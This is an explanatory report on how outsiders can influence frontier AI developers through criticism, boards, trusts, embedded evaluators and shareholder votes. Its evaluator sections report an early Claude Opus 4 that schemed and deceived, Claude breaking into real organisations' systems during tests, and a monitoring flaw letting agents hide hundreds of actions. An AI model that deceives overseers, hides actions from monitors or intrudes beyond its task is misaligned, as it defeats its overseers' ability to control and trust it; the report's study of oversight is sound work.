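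In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed further signs of racing, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. They include a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Both lists can be accurate, since a company can give up revenue for safety and still build more powerful models as fast as it can.

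Anthropic's defenders can point out that the race would go on without it. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, Yeni Şafak notes, and Chinese developers are not far behind, so removing one of the three might delay a given level of AI by only a few months. But Amodei himself considers a six-week delay very substantial. By that standard, speeding up Anthropic's competitors by a few weeks matters too.

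Amodei also argues that abstaining could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. This is a reason for democratic countries to have strong developers, but they already had OpenAI and Google when Anthropic was founded.

Mowshowitz points out that a company can set an example without leading. It could adopt the same practices and use them to recruit, but release a model only after a competitor had released one as strong. Anthropic did much the same with its first Claude. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. According to Calvin's list, however, Anthropic had earlier said that "you can't do safety from second place".

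A company that followed its competitors instead of leading would have weaker models, so it would sell less and might attract fewer of the researchers whose choices are supposed to influence the others. Nobody has measured how much influence it would lose, so Amodei's preference for leading, which also best suits his company's business, rests mostly on judgement.

How good the "top" is also matters. If careful engineering and moderate caution are enough to make AI safe, spreading Anthropic's practices could justify some acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks those practices are still far from adequate, and that Anthropic is encouraging its competitors to develop superintelligence faster in return for improvements that won't protect anyone once it exists.

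### The MisAnthropic statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject what they called its attempt to amass power.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' three charges against Anthropic. They say the company warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage. They also say that in February it weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, by dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. According to Mint, those bills were in California and New York.

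At least 80 people had signed the statement when The National reported on it, and more than 1,000 had by 24 November. The signatories disagree about almost everything else in AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, a co-author of *Exit vs. Voice*, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found.

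The wide range of critics makes it harder to blame the statement on one faction, but several signatories have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models that compete with Claude. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. The charges could still be true, and anyone can check most of them against Anthropic's own publications.

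The coalition's breadth also limited what it could ask for. People who want AI to stop and people who want it to go faster cannot easily agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and the statement contains no specific demand. Tegmark separately urged investors to think twice before buying the shares, but they rose on their first day of trading.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, and it does not appear to have published a direct reply. Amodei did answer other critics, who had accused the company of planning to hand power to AI systems, in an essay on X on 30 November. He admitted to "many mistakes" but wrote that Anthropic's record supported its overall strategy.

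The organisers also accuse Anthropic of weakening its critics. They argue that safety organisations have said little against it because its leaders built most of the field and are "roughly its sole funder", and because researchers fear losing grants or jobs. The funding claim is exaggerated, since Moskovitz's philanthropy has funded the field for years. But Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and the company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Much of the money for independent safety work may soon come from people who became rich through one developer. That could make a careful rival harder to criticise, even if it improves its competitors' conduct.

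### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, largely confirms that the company both warns about self-improving AI and is counting on it. It describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which may give Anthropic a competitive advantage. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its competitors without it. Tegmark accused the company of boasting about this in private, but the prospectus was already public by the time of the statement.

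Anthropic also warned investors that AI research might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Flaws in one model could pass to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Claude also does a growing share of the company's safety research, so a model working against its developers could undermine the research needed to catch it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic expects it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as they get better at hiding their aims.

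These warnings are only modest evidence of candour, because companies selling shares routinely list every danger they can think of, partly to guard against lawsuits. Readers also disagree about whether Anthropic has said enough. Journalists remarked on the 93 pages of risks, but Mowshowitz thinks the company mentions the danger to humanity only briefly and plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety.

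In the passages on competition in its draft prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". It also calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports, so any delay that its competitors don't share is expensive.

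Safety work also competes with new models for computing power and skilled staff. The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety. In a blog post in September, the company said safety received 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July. For the part of that work done by AI, the share was 12 per cent. These figures show only roughly how Anthropic divides its effort, because they cover one week and leave out safety researchers' salaries.

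The law allows Anthropic to put safety ahead of profit. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But the directors decide how to weigh these, and this duty doesn't require Anthropic to slow down when its competitors won't.

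Mowshowitz had taken the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but five weeks later the company announced the delay to its next pretraining run without waiting for a competitor to agree. The delay is probably a bigger sacrifice than most of the practices that competitors have copied. If OpenAI or Google now delays a model too, without being forced to by a law or a security incident, Amodei will have his first good example of a competitor making a serious sacrifice to follow Anthropic.

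## Sitting on the board or evaluating from inside

People who neither work for a developer nor start a rival can still gain inside access to one as directors or evaluators. Directors oversee the chief executive and can usually dismiss them. Evaluators test the company's models and safeguards and report what they find. Before accepting either post, or trusting someone who holds it, it helps to ask what the holder may see and stop, who can remove them and who pays them.

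### A board seat and a $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz largely funds, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, and Musk and other backers had pledged it $1 billion, so it did not badly need the money. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, which would let it influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI.

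There is little public evidence of what the seat achieved. During Karnofsky's four years on the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft and began selling access to GPT-3. The for-profit arm capped investors' returns and remained under the nonprofit's control, and Karnofsky may have helped secure those limits. But nobody has shown that OpenAI would have acted differently without him. The grant gave OpenAI the visible approval of a leading funder of AI safety research, which may have helped it recruit people who cared about safety.

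Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined a few months later. If the grant helped her get the seat, its largest effect was her vote to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Toner, Ilya Sutskever, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They had the legal power to do this because the nonprofit's board controlled the company and investors had no vote.

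The directors held out for less than five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had learned of Altman's removal only minutes before the public did. On 20 November it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, since investors had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

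The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not replace the staff, money and computing power that would leave with him. Microsoft's offer also made a coordinated exit unusually easy. The employees all had jobs waiting there, so they risked little by leaving and their threat to do so was credible.

The board weakened its position by explaining almost nothing. Employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and a decision whose reasons they did not know. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the board's power to stop a launch was already of limited use, because directors might not hear about the launch in time.

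The episode only partly tested whether a board can stop something dangerous. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new directors concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. But a board that tried to block a dangerous model would face much the same opponents. Directors who expect such a dispute need a way to hear from staff without going through the chief executive. They also need reasons they can publish on the first day and a successor whom senior researchers will work for.

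### Who controls OpenAI now

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still formally controls the company. In October 2025 a restructuring turned OpenAI's profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form that Anthropic has. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The Foundation can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, but at the time nearly all of its own directors, including Altman, also sat on the corporation's board, so it was unlikely to overrule that board.

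The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the restructuring, let it proceed on certain conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee can also order the company to hold back a model. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. Altman, one of the committee's original members, left it in September 2024.

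Kolter's committee has a power that no outside evaluator has, and state officials can press OpenAI to respect it. The committee is not known to have used this power against management's wishes. The conditions could also weaken. A critic of OpenAI's direction told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

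### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a Class T share that pays nothing but lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust gained this power in stages. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it would first choose one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trustees would also receive advance notice of certain important decisions.

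The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. Their power is therefore slow to take effect, and it works only if they know enough to recognize when they need to use it.

Shareholders elect the remaining directors, and the founders control that vote. Their majority comes from a Class F share, held by a company that the seven founders own together. Each founder still in that company has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven can decide the outcome. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders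 remaining.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors |
| F | The seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

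The trust does not have final authority. In June 2026 Fortune described a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of investors end the arrangement. After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic's employees could help to defeat the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023. If Anthropic's employees sided with the trust, the founders would find the trust much harder to overrule. Employees who want someone to be able to restrain the founders therefore have a reason to care about their limited votes.

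The trustees' experience also affects what the trust is likely to stop. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees in late October were a national security specialist, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on controlling advanced AI, was among the first trustees but left in 2024 for a government post. Mowshowitz thinks the present group seems better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. They might well act against fraud or a chief executive who misled them, but they would probably rely on other people to tell them that a model's test results were alarming.

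Some of those people could come from the board's safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL reports that Anthropic has also used an exemption from the stock exchange's independence rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations. Anthropic's scaling policy gives the trust a say on major advances in capability, alongside the chief executive, the board and a senior safety officer, but the trust is not known to have blocked anything. The company can also rewrite the policy, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads as a plan and not a commitment.

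### How outside evaluators get access

Evaluators have no votes and generally depend on the developer for access. Usually, a company gives an organisation early access to a model, often for only a few weeks, and some internal information. The evaluator tests the model for dangerous abilities or signs that it deceives its operators, sends the company its findings and publishes what their agreement permits.

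METR has gradually obtained more than this. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw unpublished drafts of Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their users. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Testing only released models would miss these, which a developer may use for months before selling them.

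Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue their own aims while hiding this from their operators. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for a wider range of dangers. Taxpayers fund it, so it does not need a developer's money, and it employs people with security clearances who can study weapons risks. But it has no legal power to demand a model or delay a launch. Developers promised before the British summit of November 2023 to let governments test new models, yet Politico reported the following April that most had still not given the institute access before release.

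The institute and Apollo have both influenced models that developers were preparing or already selling. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, which schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice, said it had largely fixed the underlying problem and released a later version. Anthropic was still training the model and might have fixed the problem anyway, but Apollo gave it a strong reason to make sure. OpenAI said the same year that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of them. No outside evaluator is known to have kept a finished model off the market.

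Preparing records for an outside evaluator can also uncover problems before testing starts. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. While collecting records to send to METR in August 2026, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic might never have noticed the missing batch if it had not been preparing records for METR.

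### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR reviewed two of its chapters. METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the report for its first review, published on 20 October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR said Anthropic's comments had not changed any of its conclusions.

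In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, was probably low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

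Anthropic can fairly say that METR agreed with its conclusion, but the agreement is less reassuring than it seems. A model that is safe because it lacks ability becomes more dangerous as it improves, which may not be true of a model that is safe because it has good aims. If METR is right, the best argument that Claude is safe is that it lacks ability, and that argument weakens with each new generation.

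For the second review, METR had much deeper access and studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that the risk from the company's models in July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. In an accompanying study, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

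The threshold matters because Anthropic both sets it and decides whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. Such changes may be improvements, but an outsider who sees only the company's verdict can't tell whether a model passed only because the test became easier. An evaluator who has seen the internal evidence is much better placed to dispute the verdict.

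Readers still could not check all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which Mowshowitz complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was allowed to say that some of the findings most important to its conclusions were missing. Telling readers this is better than leaving an unmarked gap, since they know how far they are relying on METR's judgement, but other researchers cannot check that judgement for mistakes.

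These reviews have more clearly changed what Anthropic writes than what it does. METR judged that a chapter of the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text (METR, 2026). It is harder to find a training run or release that Anthropic altered because of a METR review.

### Embedded evaluators by December

In September Amodei and Altman promised embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Such evaluators could watch how staff make decisions and investigate unexpected results without relying on documents the company chose. Their companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides only for independent external auditors or evaluators.

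Negotiations were difficult because both developers feared leaks of trade secrets and initially sought a lot of control over what evaluators could publish. Their fears had some basis, since METR's *Updates* record that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions,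 which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI had tried a more restricted arrangement in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test its system for monitoring AI agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not say what OpenAI had removed from the summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not checked this.

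On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, examined in detail.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models covertly resist their developers | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
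| Transluce | Spends six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Studies what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but said their access was nothing like employee-level access. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. None of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

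The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn objected that this structure would let the company hide what it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why evaluators were still bargaining over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them far more. OpenAI's defenders can reply that these are pilots and that embedded work has no agreed standards. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access. But Anthropic gave METR much more access within five weeks of making the same promise, so practical obstacles can't fully explain the difference.

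### Depending on the company under review

An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill may soften its findings without being asked. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault, and an evaluator would find and report the fault nine times in ten and never raises false alarms. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is about 2 per cent. If the evaluator fears losing access and would report the fault only half the time, the chance after a clean report is about 11 per cent, and readers can't tell which kind of evaluator wrote the report.

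Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the MisAnthropic statement, has reported that some safety groups feared that criticising Anthropic could harm their relationships or funding. He was gathering support against the company, so he had a reason to stress these fears, but they are plausible because developers provide the models that these groups study and employ many of their friends and former colleagues.

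METR's record offers some evidence on the other side. It publicly criticised Anthropic's February report and still received the deepest access that the company has announced. Days after that announcement, METR published its harsh October review. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August. It does not accept payment from developers for evaluating them, though it has used free access to their models. Few organisations could replace it, and a developer that expelled it would attract suspicion. A small, little-known evaluator that depends on one contract has much less protection.

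Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Its first embedded evaluator was nevertheless the consultancy Accenture, its business partner since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, while a group of evaluators has argued that evaluators should not have other significant business with the developer they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the staff who manage the partnership would prefer not to upset a client. A similar question arises with Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down.

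Paying evaluators from independent funds would help, but developers would still choose whom to admit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in Gujarat, India, in a study published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

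An AI evaluation is harder to check than a measurement of a chimney's emissions, and few organisations can do one competently, so assigning evaluators at random might sometimes give a developer a weak one. It would be easier to pay evaluators from a central fund and have a second team recheck important findings. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, and can decline to renew an agreement with one that embarrasses them.

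## Holding, voting and selling shares

A developer's shareholders could in principle vote to change how it behaves. Investors can also sell their shares or refuse to buy any, which campaigners call divestment when the reason is the company's conduct. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) sets out the conditions under which voting achieves more than selling, but most AI developers don't meet them.

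### Why a small shareholder votes for prevention

In the model, a company does harm worth *h* to the wider world. Preventing the harm would cost its shareholders *d*. Society gains from prevention if *h* is greater than *d*. Each shareholder has a social weight, λ, which measures how much they care about other people's gains and losses compared with their own. Someone with a λ of 0.01 values a dollar for a stranger as much as a cent for themselves, and someone with a λ of zero is purely selfish.

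Suppose the shareholders vote on whether to pay for prevention. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company loses *s* × *d* if the vote passes. The rest of the world gains *h*, less the part of the cost that the other shareholders pay. She votes for prevention if:

λ × [*h* − (1 − *s*) × *d*] > *s* × *d*

If *h* is $150 million, *d* is $100 million, λ is 0.01 and she owns one ten-thousandth of the company, prevention costs her $10,000. Other people gain $150 million and lose $99.99 million, a net gain of $50.01 million. Weighted by λ, that gain is worth $500,100 to her, which is more than her $10,000 cost, so she votes in favour. She would do the same with any λ above 0.0002.

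Large owners are much harder to persuade, because they pay more of the cost themselves.

| Stake in the company | Owner's share of the cost | λ needed to vote for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | $10,000 | 0.0002 |
| One fifth | $20 million | 0.29 |
| All of it | $100 million | 0.67 |

Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 was polluting the Ohio River with a toxic substance. Estimates based on court documents put the cost of burning the waste at $19 million and the harm from releasing it at $350 million, but DuPont did not burn it. Incineration would have cost the Bronfman family, which owned about a fifth of the company, $3.8 million, while someone with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents. Nobody has shown that the family took part in the decision, but the comparison explains why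 the model favours votes by people who own a little of everything.

### Why selling does less

Selling works through the share price. If enough investors refuse to own harmful companies, those companies' share prices fall, and managers who want a higher price may pay to prevent the harm and win the investors back. But selfish investors buy the cheaper shares, which limits the fall.

The model gives the size of this effect. Let *m* be the fraction of investors who refuse to own harmful companies. Let *k* be the cost of prevention divided by the reward for risk, which is the profit that investors expect from a company beyond what they paid for it. The fraction of companies that reform is then:

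*m* × [1 − *k* × (1 − *m*)]

If a tenth of investors sell, 5.5 per cent of companies reform when *k* is 0.5, and 1 per cent when *k* is 1. When *k* is 2, no company reforms until more than half of all investors have sold.

Selling also demands more of investors than voting does, because sellers give up the better returns that harmful companies now offer. In the model, nobody sells unless λ × *h* is at least three-quarters of *d*. With the figures above, an investor would need a λ of at least 0.5 to sell, which is 2,500 times the weight needed to vote for prevention. The shareholder in the example would therefore vote for prevention but keep her shares if she lost the vote.

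### When most investors are selfish

The comparison changes if more than half of investors have a λ of zero. They vote against prevention because it costs them something, so the minority who care lose every vote. If that minority sells instead, it may still lower share prices enough for a few companies to reform. Selling then does at least as well as voting, though it can't reform every company. Determined sellers may also push companies into prevention that costs more than the harm it prevents.

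The case for voting rests on several assumptions, most importantly that the vote binds the company. It also depends on everyone knowing *h* and *d*, and on shareholders voting as though their own ballot will decide the result. Somebody must also pay to get the question on the ballot. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a fund could do this and charge its investors a fee. If the campaign cost $1 million in the example, only people with a λ above 0.02 would join such a fund. The shareholder with a λ of 0.01 would vote for prevention but not help pay for the campaign.

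AI developers fit these assumptions badly. Shareholder proposals at American companies are nearly always advisory, so directors can ignore one that passes. Nobody knows *h* for a powerful new model, and informed people's estimates range from almost nothing to human extinction, so shareholders with the same values may still vote differently.

Competition makes prevention less worthwhile too. Suppose one developer spends $100 million to avoid $150 million of harm, but a competitor then releases a similar model and causes 40 per cent of that harm anyway. The first developer has prevented only $90 million of harm, so even a generous shareholder should vote against the spending. Someone who owned shares in every developer could avoid this problem by voting for caution at all of them at once. The theoretical model's result holds for such a vote, provided that shareholders mind a loss only in proportion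 to its size. But OpenAI has not listed its shares, and the founders of Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic can outvote everyone else at their companies.

### What founder control decides

Founder control is a share structure that gives founders a majority of votes whatever fraction of the company they own. Broccardo and colleagues expected that founders who foresaw shareholder pressure would adopt such protections before selling any shares. Anthropic's founders adopted them before the company's listing in November 2026.

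At Alphabet, Google's parent company, insiders hold nearly all the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. These shares make up 6.9 per cent of all shares but 58.9 per cent of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7 per cent of the votes. Before the annual meeting on 5 June 2026, Alphabet (2026) recommended voting against every shareholder proposal. All ten failed, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which takes the totals from the company's regulatory filing.

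Four of the ten were about AI. The most popular asked for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses to train AI, and received 12.21 per cent of the vote. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, so the analysis estimates how other shareholders voted by assuming that every Class B share was voted as the board recommended. Removing those 8.36 billion votes leaves about 4 billion, of which roughly 1.5 billion, or 37.6 per cent, were in favour of the report.

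*Meta AGM Results* makes a similar calculation for Meta's 2026 meeting by removing Mark Zuckerberg's 3.4 billion votes.

| Proposal in 2026 | Votes in favour | Estimate without insiders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: oversight of AI data | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: water use and AI | 1.50% | 4.6% |
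| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.10% | 95.9% |
| Meta: oversight of AI data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta: two-class share structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |

The founders' votes defeated the proposals about control, which outside shareholders overwhelmingly supported. The AI proposals would all have failed even without the founders' votes. Outside support for the AI data proposal isn't obviously growing, since Alphabet's shareholders gave it 12.31 per cent in 2025. Someone who wants shareholders to restrain these companies would therefore have to persuade the other investors as well as remove the founders' extra votes.

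These results don't show that most outside investors are selfish. Some may want safer AI but think another report would be useless. Investment funds cast many of the votes, and their managers often interpret their legal duty to clients as requiring them to vote for whatever makes the most money. The proposals were also much milder than the choice in the model. They asked for reports or for changes to a committee's duties, and none asked Alphabet or Meta to delay an AI model or spend more on testing it. A conservative campaign group, the National Legal and Policy Center, proposed the AI data report at Alphabet, and its supporters may have been more concerned about privacy or copyright than about the dangers of advanced AI.

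Amazon and Microsoft would be better places to try a stronger proposal, because their ordinary shares carry one vote each and neither company has a founder with a majority of the votes. Both also supply and part-own frontier developers. Amazon held about 15 per cent of Anthropic's shares after the IPO, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic's blockbuster IPO*. Those shares give Amazon almost no voting power at Anthropic, but Amazon's shareholders could still ask what conditions it sets when it sells computing power to Anthropic.

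The next round of proposals appeals more directly to investors' financial interests. According to its *Artificial Intelligence*, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, has filed proposals for 2027 asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to disclose what each earns from AI and what each would need to earn to justify its spending on data centres. A shareholder who cares only about returns might support this. Disclosure would not directly make any model safer, but if the figures were poor, investors might press for slower spending on financial grounds.

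When people own shares through a fund, the fund's manager usually votes on their behalf. Some managers, including BlackRock, have begun to let clients choose how to vote. An investor can also move to a fund with a better voting record. Broccardo and colleagues expect switching funds to work better than selling a company's shares, because it gives the preferred fund more votes, and no selfish buyer can cancel that out.

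### Whether losing proposals win concessions

A proposal can fail and still lead managers to act, particularly if they want to avoid another embarrassing vote. Proponents sometimes withdraw a proposal before the meeting in return for a promise. Vote tallies don't include these agreements.

Alphabet's board came closest to a concession on AI when it created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. In 2026, a Canadian church pension plan proposed adding AI oversight to the audit committee's duties, and the board cited the new committee as a reason to vote against the proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only proposal that may have influenced the company.

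A lawsuit better explains why Alphabet created the committee. Shareholders had sued its directors over the company's breaches of competition law, and in 2025 the company agreed to settle by creating a board committee on risk and compliance and spending $500 million over ten years on following the law. The committee met only once that year, and its existence is little evidence of how Google tests its models. But the case does show that shareholders can press a company through the courts even when its founders control the vote, by claiming that directors have failed in their duties. They need evidence of a breach of duty, however, and disagreeing with a decision to release a model is not enough.

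Evidence from other industries is more encouraging. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study of individual factories by Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, which found that companies reduced toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after environmental investors targeted them with proposals. They also cite research showing that responsible funds have had some success in private talks with managers. Outsiders can measure factory emissions more easily than how carefully a developer tests a model, so an AI company could more easily satisfy investors with a policy document.

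There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer changing how it trains or tests models in return for investors withdrawing a shareholder proposal. Private agreements may exist. Investors who make one should insist on announcing its terms, because otherwise no one can later show that the company broke it.

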